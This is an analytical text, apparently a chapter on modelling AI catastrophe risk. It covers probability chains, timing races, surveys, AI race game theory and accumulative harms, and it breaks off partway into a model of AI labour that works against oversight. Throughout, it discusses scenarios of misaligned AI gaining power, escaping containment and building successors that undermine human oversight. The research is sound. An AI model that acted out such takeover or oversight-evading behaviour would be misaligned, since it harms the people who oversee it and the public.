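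The error comes from using an average where the chain needs a conditional probability. The 0.2 gives hard and easy worlds equal weight. But if developers have deployed a misaligned system, that is evidence that alignment is hard. Five sixths of the futures with deployment are hard ones, so the probability of step 2 given step 1 is:

5/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.05 = 0.3

With this number in step 2, the chain gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5%. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For the first two steps, the product of the averages is 0.06 and the covariance is 0.03.

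The original 3% could still be right. If the expert who supplied the 0.2 had already treated deployment as evidence about alignment, then 0.2 is the correct conditional probability, the hard-world figure for step 2 should be 0.23 instead of 0.35, and the total is still 3%.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If governments block deployment when they see signs that alignment is hard, the probability of step 1 might be 0.1 in the hard world and 0.5 in the easy one. With the other figures unchanged, the total is 1.5%.

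The split matters for policy even when it doesn't change the total. In the table, 97% of the catastrophes happen in the hard world. A perfect monitoring tool that works only if alignment is easy would reduce the risk from 4.5% to 4.4%. A mediocre tool that halves the probability of step 2 only if alignment is hard would reduce it to 2.3%. An analyst can't distinguish between these tools with the base model's three parameters and needs six.

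### Which comes first

The base model has a horizon of 2050 but doesn't include the timing of events before then. The order of events matters if something could end the danger for good, such as a reliable alignment method that every developer uses, because it would help only if it arrived before the catastrophe.

Let h be the yearly rate of catastrophe while the problem remains unsolved, and r the yearly rate at which a lasting solution arrives. A rate of 0.02 means that the probability of the event in any short period is 0.02 times the length of the period in years. If both rates are constant, the probability that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(h+r)t). For the catastrophe to come first, at about time t, neither event can have happened earlier and the catastrophe must happen in the next short interval dt. The probability of that is h e^(−(h+r)t) dt. Adding up all the intervals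 from now until T gives:

P(catastrophe first) = h/(h+r) × (1 − e^(−(h+r)T))

The first factor is the probability that, if either event happens by time T, it is the catastrophe. The second is the probability that either event happens by then.

Suppose dangerous systems exist from 2030, so T is 20 years, and let h be 0.02 and r be 0.05. The probability that the catastrophe comes first is 21.5%, the probability that the solution comes first is 53.8%, and the probability that neither happens by 2050 is 24.7%. If no solution can arrive, r is zero and the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 33%.

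Two shortcuts give wrong answers. The first is to add "no solution arrives by 2050" to the chain as another step. Its probability is 37%, and 37% of 33% is about 12%. This is too low because it counts a solution in 2049 as preventing a catastrophe in 2035. The second is to assume that the event with the shorter median wait comes first. At these rates, the median wait is about 14 years for a solution and 35 years for a catastrophe, but without a time limit, the catastrophe still comes first in 29% of futures.

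Constant rates are rarely realistic. If research produces nothing for ten years and then r jumps to 0.1, the average rate is still 0.05, but the risk rises from 21.5% to 27.7%. To account for changing rates, the analyst can apply the formula to each period separately and carry forward the probability that neither a catastrophe nor a solution has occurred yet. The formula also assumes that a solution removes the danger completely, and that work on a solution doesn't change the rate of catastrophe, which would be false for research that improves both alignment and capabilities.

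Suppose the expert assumed in the base model that no lasting solution would arrive, and that the 3% risk is spread over 2030 to 2050 at a constant rate. Then h is about 0.0015. If r is 0.05, the total risk falls to 1.9%, just below the 2% threshold at which the government would pay for monitoring.

### Carlsmith's chain as a race

An entry in an AI risk essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, applies this idea to Carlsmith's model. Its author, a health economist, compares the model to a hurdles race with one runner. The hurdles are Carlsmith's premises, and a runner who clears them all gets to press a button that destroys humanity. Carlsmith asks whether that runner finishes, but the author thinks the contest's question is which of several runners finishes first, since AI can't destroy humanity if people are already extinct or have already learned to align AI perfectly.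 Carlsmith's model doesn't date the individual steps, so it can't be used to work out who wins.

The essay's model has three competing outcomes:

- Out-of-control AI: the system passes Carlsmith's steps. The model assumes that someone always invents the AI before 2070.
- A good AI outcome: researchers solve alignment so completely that the risk from out-of-control AI falls to zero.
- An unrelated catastrophe: a totalitarian government takes over the world, a disaster such as an asteroid or pandemic kills everyone, or people deliberately use AI to kill or subjugate humanity. A totalitarian takeover can happen from today. The model counts natural disasters and pandemics only after AI exists, and tests for deliberate misuse once.

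Most of the inputs came from the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The answers implied a 17.8% risk of catastrophe once AI exists, including 9.7% from out-of-control AI. The median date for catastrophe fell between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. Using only the medians would imply that alignment is always solved a few years too late.

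The author fixed the probability of each step at its survey average, drew the times between events at random from the survey answers, and simulated thousands of times which event would come first. The rates of extinction and totalitarian takeover came from published estimates. Where respondents gave no date for solving alignment, the author assumed they thought it was impossible. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% without timing to 6.7% with it, mainly because opinions about dates vary widely. About 20% of responses put alignment before catastrophe, but the medians don't show this.

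In the sensitivity analysis, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to solve alignment. Each year of delay raises the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, though the author doubts that the model can support so precise a claim. In a rougher variant, a reliable test for misalignment also counts as a solution if it arrives early enough, which lowers the risk further.

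The author acknowledges several weaknesses in the race model. It treats alignment as a single event, when it may take many steps. Progress might depend more on money or expertise than on time, and governments might change their funding as the danger becomes clearer. Some of the survey questions were also ambiguous. Textbooks advise against forcing dates into a structure like Carlsmith's, and the author came to agree. Carlsmith's simpler model avoids several of these problems because it leaves out timing, so the author recommends the race model only for questions that involve dates.

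The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% came from both the new structure and new inputs. The author didn't revise the probability of any step, so the fall doesn't reflect greater optimism about, say, containing a rogue system. But the race needs dates and rates of other disasters, which the chain had no place for, and the size of the fall depended on the dates survey respondents gave. If they had all expected alignment to take 500 years, the same structure would have given a figure much closer to 9.8%.

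The fall also exaggerates how much safer we are because, as the author points out, quite a lot of the missing probability went to other disasters. The formula shows the same effect. Adding an unrelated catastrophe with a yearly rate of 0.01 to the earlier example lowers the risk from AI from 21.5% to 20%, because some futures end before AI can cause a catastrophe. But the unrelated catastrophe comes first in another 10% of futures, so the total risk rises to 30%, which a government looking only at the AI figure would miss.

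### When the probabilities are uncertain

Bates's race model fixes the probabilities and varies the dates, whereas the companion essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, kept Carlsmith's chain and varied the probabilities. Bates wrote the essay for an earlier contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own central estimate of the risk was 15%. A search of two online forums found eleven suitable models, but ten were reviews of Carlsmith that reused his structure with different numbers.

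Bates therefore surveyed 42 people, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked about an AGI that already exists, and it separated deliberate misuse from loss of control. These were the averages, with each step conditional on the ones above it:

| Step | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
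| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Most of the gap between the experts and everyone else comes from the fifth step, which is about whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI.

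The essay then uses a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied to the question of why we see no aliens. For each step, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, so the six answers may come from six different people. It multiplies the answers and repeats this 5,000 times. In about half the runs the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. The simple mean was 9.65%, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%.

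The headline figure is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. This gives much more weight to very low probabilities than a simple mean does.

The results are lopsided because a high answer to one question can't make up for a low answer to another. Bates gives the example of four answers of 60% followed by one of 10%, which multiply to about 1%. Even if a sixth answer is 100%, the product stays at about 1%.

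In a smaller example, three steps each have a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The three values are equally likely, and each step is independent of the others. The average for each step is 0.5, so the mean risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But the risk is 8% or less in 16 of the 27 possible combinations, and the median is 8%. Compared with fixing each step at 0.5, uncertainty about the steps lowers the median without changing the mean.

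To check that the method itself wasn't creating the effect, Bates varied each of Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1%. The result almost exactly matched Carlsmith's, as it should with so little uncertainty.

### Which average is the risk?

The essay says that the risk is almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts believe. Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected that this confuses the typical simulated world with the overall probability. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

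Another commenter illustrated the point with a bet in which you win $80 or lose $20. Suppose you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is then 25%, so you gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and if you relied on it you would turn down a good bet.

The critics are right. A government with a 2% threshold needs the simple mean, because that is the probability that the catastrophe happens. Calculating the mean doesn't require a simulation. If the answers to different questions are independent, it equals the product of the simple averages for each step. That product, which a commenter asked for, is 9.74%. It differs slightly from 9.65% because of random sampling and missing answers. There are decent arguments for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several experts' forecasts of the same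 event, but they don't apply here because the simulated worlds aren't forecasters.

In reply, the author said that the distribution matters more than any single average, and compared the problem to buying a house. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year, but the chance is 50% for those wired by a bad electrician and 1% for the others. The best plan is to find out who wired yours, because you would sell or rewire a badly wired house but do little about a well-wired one. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly argues that including dimensions of uncertainty in qualitative discussion can help people understand how likely an AI catastrophe is.

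The house analogy works well for the hard and easy worlds in the base model. The risk is 8.75% in the hard world and 0.25% in the easy one, so the government should pay for monitoring in one but not the other, and research that reveals which world we live in could be very valuable. The analogy works less well for the survey. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either so easy that we almost certainly survive or so hard that we almost certainly don't. The survey records the same answer for both. A simulated world may therefore have a low risk just because the computer happened to pick an optimist's answer, and there may be no fact about alignment for researchers to discover.

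Picking each answer from a different person also removes any dependence between the steps. A commenter described Aida, who gives every step 10%, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and about 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because nearly every mix includes at least one of Aida's answers.

The real survey shows a weaker version of this. The simple mean was 17.3% when the author kept each respondent's answers together and about 9.6% when the answers were mixed. The geometric mean of odds was 2.3% and 1.6% respectively. Missing answers explain part of the difference. The author thought an error of about 50% wasn't serious when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. But keeping answers together changed the mean more than adding timing changed the race model's result. The race model also fixes each step at its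 average, so its starting figure of 9.8% may be too low for the same reason.

The analyst should keep the dependence if pessimists give high answers throughout because they think one underlying fact, such as alignment being hard, makes every step likely. If they are just gloomy, mixing the answers removes a bias. She could find out which is true by asking respondents for their reasons.

The headline figure is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Removing outliers, including the lowest tenth of the answers, raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%, mostly because it excluded a few very confident optimists. After that, answers differed by an order of magnitude only on the step about containing AGI.

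### What the model multiplies

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers and how to average them, the median risk would depend on the framing. In Carlsmith's chain, the probability of catastrophe is a product, so uncertainty about the steps pushes the median risk below the mean. If humanity survives only when several things all go right, as Soares thinks, the probability of survival is the product, and the same uncertainty pushes the median risk above the mean. With the three uncertain steps from the earlier example, the mean chance of survival is 12.5% and the median is 8%, so the mean risk is 87.5% and the median risk is 92%.

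Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories look like Soares's framing, but they work like Carlsmith's chain because the probability of catastrophe is again the product. An analyst has to look at what the model multiplies, rather than the name of the framing, to tell which way uncertainty will push the median.

This weakens the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world, because that claim depends partly on using Carlsmith's structure. A critic of *Dissolving AI Risk* guessed that a similar survey based on Soares's framing would give far higher but equally biased estimates. Respondents who are unsure tend to answer close to 50%, which lowers the estimated risk when catastrophe requires many steps and raises it when survival requires many steps. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggests the multiple-stage fallacy as a likely reason for their disagreement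 with Carlsmith about the overall risk.

The critic wanted to weight several model structures and average their results. The author replied that only Carlsmith had published a structure with numbers, and that people who disagree with it should publish their own. Both points are reasonable, but the lack of a rival model doesn't make Carlsmith's more likely to be right.

### Changing one thing at a time

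If the analyst adds both alignment difficulty and timing to the base model, the total only moves from 3% to 2.9%, but each has a large effect by itself:

| Model | Total |
|---|---|
| Base model | 3% |
| Base model with timing | 1.9% |
| Base model with hard and easy alignment | 4.5% |
| Both additions | 2.9% |

If she had stopped after adding timing, she would have advised the government not to pay for monitoring. But her register of omissions lists dependence between the probabilities as something to add if the estimate falls below 2%. When she adds it, the estimate rises back above 2%, and she again advises the government to pay for monitoring.

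She should run the neutral-value check before she enters her real estimates, so that she doesn't mistake an error in the structure for the effect of new inputs. With r at zero and the base model's numbers in both worlds, the total should be 3%. The equivalent check in the race model would be to make alignment impossible and switch off the unrelated catastrophes, which should give about 9.8%. Switching alignment and the unrelated catastrophes back on separately would then show how much each contributes to the fall.

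The size of the change attributed to a factor can depend on the order in which the analyst adds the factors. Timing lowers the total risk by 1.1 percentage points if she adds it first and by 1.6 if she adds it second, because alignment difficulty has already raised the total. The multipliers are almost the same in either order, about 0.64 for timing and about 1.5 for alignment difficulty. For a chain, she should therefore log the multiplier as well as the new total.

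The multipliers can still leave out an interaction. So far, r has been 0.05 in both worlds, but researchers will probably take longer to solve alignment if it is hard. If r is 0.02 in the hard world and 0.08 in the easy one, its average is unchanged, but the total rises from 2.9% to 3.7%. This increase comes from the interaction between the two factors, so it needs its own entry in the log, with a note that it disappears when r is the same in both worlds.

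## Adding rivals, feedback and harms that accumulate

Every probability in the base model is an input that nothing else in the model can change. For example, the analyst sets the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system at 0.3. But a developer may cut corners if it expects a rival to do so, and a society that has just been through one crisis may handle the next one badly. A list of steps represents these situations poorly, because the probabilities depend on how people respond and on what has already gone wrong.

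### A race with four quantities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model, which other researchers have since extended, of n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

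Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities only go up to 0.5 and a small one if they go up to 10.

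The probability of disaster comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is ε/µ times se. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/n. At the equilibrium these are equal:

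se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

When every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader can be that safe without tempting the second team to overtake it, so a narrower lead makes the race more dangerous.

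Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. The full results are:

| What each team knows | Disaster probability at low µ | At higher µ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Its own | 1 − µn/((n+1)(en−e+1)), if µ < en−e+1 | (en−e+1)ⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

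With µ set to 2, the formulas give these figures:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak, because they then have less reason to take risks.

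Two of the patterns have exceptions. First, adding teams can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, with µ at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are less likely than two to be all weak. Second, public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low. With two teams, µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 41.7% if capabilities are public and 55.6% if they are private.

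Nobody knows how to measure µ for real AI companies, so the direction of the model's results is more useful than the percentages. The assumption that safety work slows companies down has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited.

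The race can serve as a module for step 1 of the base model if we treat 1 − s as the chance that the winner deploys a misaligned system. With no information, two teams, enmity e = 1 and µ = 1.4, this chance is 0.3, as before. A third team raises it to 0.53, and raises the total risk from 3% to 5.3% if the other two steps don't change. With two teams, reducing enmity to 0.7 would lower the risk to zero. No government should believe this result, because in the model a team that takes every precaution can't have an accident.

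### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They model two states, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability:

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

The new parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the leader is certain to win, and for two states with public information the choices and payoffs become those of the 2013 model. The larger model is therefore a nested extension of the 2013 model, with infinity as the neutral value of m.

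States still choose the same or less safety when they have more to lose from a rival's victory, and the race is still safest when states don't know even their own capabilities. But the comparison between public and private information now depends on m. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, and both cut corners if they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains them little, so public information is safer. In one of the examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m passes 6.

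Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. The case fits the model well, but they chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the fit is weak evidence that it is right.

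They also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, because a state can cause a disaster with a test even if it never wins. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and overall safety falls.

Their model has only two states, so it can't retest the result about the number of teams, but that result has some support elsewhere. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

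Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, changed what the players want. In the 2013 model, a disaster is at worst as bad as a hated rival's success. Roussel and colleagues let it be much worse. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a racing winner causes a catastrophe with probability 15%. The cost of the catastrophe, C, is measured in units of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

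- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In the middle range, which is new, a treaty could work if each side trusted the other to keep it. When the states are unequal, the leader could also pause while the weaker state races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but we can't infer from it whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 9.

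All these races happen in a single round, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, even during a pause.

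If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the equilibrium is for them to keep pace with safety research instead. At levels in between, either behavior can be an equilibrium, so two identical industries could behave in opposite ways depending on what each firm expects of the other. The chain's single value of 0.3 would hide this, since it might be an average of a cautious industry and a reckless one.

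Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that breaks the understanding can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This finding is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, which applies to a single round where a team uses information to judge whether gambling is worthwhile. Firms in a continuing relationship can also use it to catch each other cheating. A regulator who wants companies to disclose their capabilities therefore has to judge whether they can still respond to one another, and she could choose the wrong policy if she relied on the 2013 model alone.

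### Harm that builds up

Rivalry can speed up a takeover, but some writers doubt that catastrophe requires one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

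A takeover chain lacks a variable for resilience, which carries damage over from one year to the next. In the base model, every system that tries to gain power therefore faces the same society. A healthy society might survive a disrupted election or a week without electricity, but the same shock could be fatal after years of damage to courts, markets and public trust.

Kasirzadeh points to harms that researchers have already studied in AI systems, such as misinformation, surveillance and leaks of private data, and uses systems analysis to explain how they might combine. The strongest objection is that societies also repair themselves. These harms are real, but their existence doesn't show that they build up faster than people can deal with them. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper. Without a threshold or a rate of repair, it is hard to say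 how ten fairly calm years should change our confidence in the hypothesis.

Bales proposes a more specific mechanism in his polycrisis model. In this model, AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result is an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions.

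The missing variable in this case is society's capacity to respond, which all the harms reduce. Dealing with cyberattacks uses money and staff that a government needs for other problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is going wrong. Rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to act. The effects can also form a loop. Disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more likely to believe disinformation.

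Most of Bales's evidence is for individual links in his loop. At its peaks, Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity, and a single cyberattack on the service, WannaCry, cost £92 million. Historians and economists have argued that inequality contributes to political instability. But Bales also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, which would weaken the case for one of these links.

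The main weakness is that Bales leaves out most of what could go right. AI might help defenders more than hackers, make governments more capable, or cause an accident alarming enough to prompt good regulation. Bales mentions these possibilities but sets them aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable because he claims only that a polycrisis deserves attention, but an analyst who wants to estimate its probability has to include the helpful interactions too.

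A polycrisis could also make a takeover easier. Powerful people might already have given AI systems control of armies or companies, and a weakened society would be worse at noticing and stopping an attempt to seize more control. In the base model, this would raise the probability of step 2 and perhaps step 3.

One of Bales's routes to catastrophe, systemic control loss, draws on the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, soldiers and voters. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. A takeover chain has no variable for how much institutions depend on people, and it leaves out the feedback from competition. Each organisation that hands decisions to AI puts pressure on its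 rivals to do the same, and as people lose influence, they become less able to reverse the process.

The evidence is mainly about incentives. AI is likely to become cheaper or faster than people at many tasks, and a company that refuses to use it may lose to one that does. Bales adds that AI might pursue measurable targets such as GDP at the expense of human wellbeing, which is harder to measure.

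A sceptic can reply that competition and crude targets already shape our world, and that people have often corrected the results. Bales accepts the first point but gives four reasons why AI could make things worse: power could become more concentrated, human preferences could have less influence, more capable systems could do damage on a larger scale, and nobody has experience of a society run by AI. The last is only a reason to be less certain. The sceptic's best point is that people would still have the power to stop the first stages. The main question is whether they would use it. Bales thinks that elites might benefit too much to act, and that any group that gave up AI alone would fall behind.

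### Why a new outcome changes the old numbers

Accumulating harm is also a problem for the four survival stories, in which a technical plateau, a ban, alignment or oversight saves humanity. In her reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh wants existential risk to include a future in which AI competes with people for resources and leaves them with lives so poor that it is on a par with extinction. She also wants to revise the causal routes to catastrophe to include ordinary AI spread throughout the economy. If catastrophe can happen that way, a technical plateau doesn't end the danger, because the systems we already have could still cause it.

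Her model for this is a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. Banks can hold too little cash for years and borrow from one another when they run short, so small failures don't lead to stricter rules. Then a shock arrives that the system as a whole can't absorb. Cappelen and colleagues thought an accident might persuade people to ban dangerous AI research. Vredenburgh replies that such a system may give no warning of this kind until it is close to its tipping point. She recommends something like the stress tests central banks use to find out how much banks can withstand.

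She also doubts that regulators would act in time. If they assess each new AI product separately, the added risk will look tiny and the benefit clear, so they will approve it. They might approve every product in a set they would have rejected as a whole.

It is tempting to include accumulative risk by adjusting one number. Take the moderate optimist, who gives each survival story a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones fail, for a total risk of 6.25%. Suppose she now thinks that 10% of the futures with a technical plateau end in a gradual collapse. The plateau then saves humanity in 45% of futures instead of 50%. If she changes only that figure, she gets:

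0.55 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.9%

This is wrong because in 5% of futures, AI stops advancing and society collapses anyway, and neither banning more powerful AI nor aligning a superintelligence that nobody can build will help. The correct total is 5% plus the original 6.25%, or 11.25%. If the first story fails, the chance that the other three all fail is now 11.25/55, or about 20%, instead of 12.5%.

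The later numbers changed because "the plateau fails" now covers a different set of futures. This happens whenever an analyst broadens the outcome that a chain's steps refer to, so she has to go back to the first number and check what it means under the new definition. Here she has also assumed that the other three stories still prevent every catastrophe, so she should check whether a gradual collapse could follow a ban or successful alignment too.

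### Two harms that feed each other

A small invented example shows why interacting harms need more than an extra pathway. Let x be the damage from cyberattacks and y the damage from public distrust, each on a scale where 10 means that society can no longer recover. Left alone, each harm shrinks by 10% a year as people repair the damage. But distrust makes people ignore security warnings, and successful attacks make them more distrustful, so each harm raises the other's growth rate:

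next year's x = x × (0.9 + 0.2y)

next year's y = y × (0.9 + 0.2x)

Both harms start at 1. In the first year each is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2, so it rises to 1.1. In the second year the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.22, and each harm reaches 1.23. The two stay equal because they start equal:

| Year | Each harm alone | Each harm with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
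| 3 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 2.70 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 6.54 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 14.45 |

An analyst who studied the harms separately would find that neither gets near 10. If she joined them as two pathways under an OR gate, she would still conclude there was no danger. With the feedback included, both pass 10 in the ninth year, and nearly 60% of the total rise happens in that year.

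Timing also changes what a policy has to achieve. The harms stop growing if both fall to 0.5, where the multiplier is exactly 1. The government can get there by halving both in year 0, but by year 5 it has to cut them by about 76%. It could instead improve repairs. A repair rate just above 20% is enough to make the harms shrink in year 0, but in year 5 it has to be above 41%.

Setting the 0.2 to zero restores the column for each harm alone, so this is a nested extension. The results depend heavily on the 0.2, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.08, the same starting harms would shrink every year. If distrust made people more careful about security, the number in the first equation could be negative. Using such a model to predict collapse therefore requires evidence about the size and even the sign of the interaction, so the helpful effects that Bales set aside matter a great deal.

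### When another branch is enough

Many cases don't need equations like these. If influence runs in only one direction, the analyst can add a branch. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a severe social crisis before 2050, and that it would double the probability of step 2 from 0.2 to 0.4. If the crisis doesn't depend on deployment or affect the other steps, the average probability of step 2 is 0.25 and the total risk is 3.75%. A branch is also enough for rivalry if none of the policies being compared would change how the rivals behave. The analyst can then ask an expert how likely deployment is in a competitive industry, without modeling the game between rivals.

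She needs a model of the players when a policy would change their choices. A law that slows one company may lead its rival to relax or to speed up, so she can't keep the 0.3 in step 1 fixed while she compares laws. She can often solve the game separately and put its result into the chain, as in the example with three teams. She needs a model with time steps when damage accumulates, when a measure works early but not late, or when an effect strengthens its own cause.

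Bales points out that feedback loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly, or not at all, with each round. The analyst can check how quickly it fades by calculating the first two rounds by hand. If the first round adds a to the total risk, and each later round adds a fraction f of what the previous round added, all the rounds together add a/(1 − f), as long as f is below 1.

The base model gave a total of 1.9% with timing included, just below the 2% at which the government would pay for monitoring. Suppose a feedback loop adds 0.05 percentage points in its first round. If f is 0.1, the total settles at about 1.96%, so the advice doesn't change and the analyst can record the loop in her register of omissions. If f is 0.9, the total reaches 2.4% and the government should pay. If each round is at least as large as the last, as with the two harms, the formula no longer applies and she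 has to calculate the years one at a time.

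## A worked case: who controls the AI that builds AI

The example of two harms that feed each other used invented numbers. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model with a similar feedback loop and tried to base its numbers on evidence. The model covers AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. If those systems work against human oversight, they may build successors that do the same, and people may lose the help they need to notice. If they support oversight, they can help catch and correct the systems that don't.

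The model's output is a share of labour, not a probability. A result of 25% means that a quarter of the AI work that goes into building new AI is uncooperative. An analyst could use this to inform step 2 of the base model, where a system gains power and nobody stops it, but she couldn't replace that step's probability of 0.2 with 0.25. She would first have to estimate how likely a takeover is at each level of uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI doesn't attempt.

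### Two pools of labour

EleutherAI divides AI labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. Behaviour is uncooperative if a mature audit, run later on a preserved copy of the system and its surroundings, would flag it. Strictly, it must also be self-propagating, meaning that it tends to produce successor systems whose behaviour would also be flagged and self-propagating. Cooperative behaviour is also self-propagating, but the audit would not flag it. Each task is classified separately, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

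People also build AI, but the model holds human labour fixed while AI labour grows, so people's share of the work shrinks. The two kinds of labour are equal when removing the AI would roughly halve the rate of progress.

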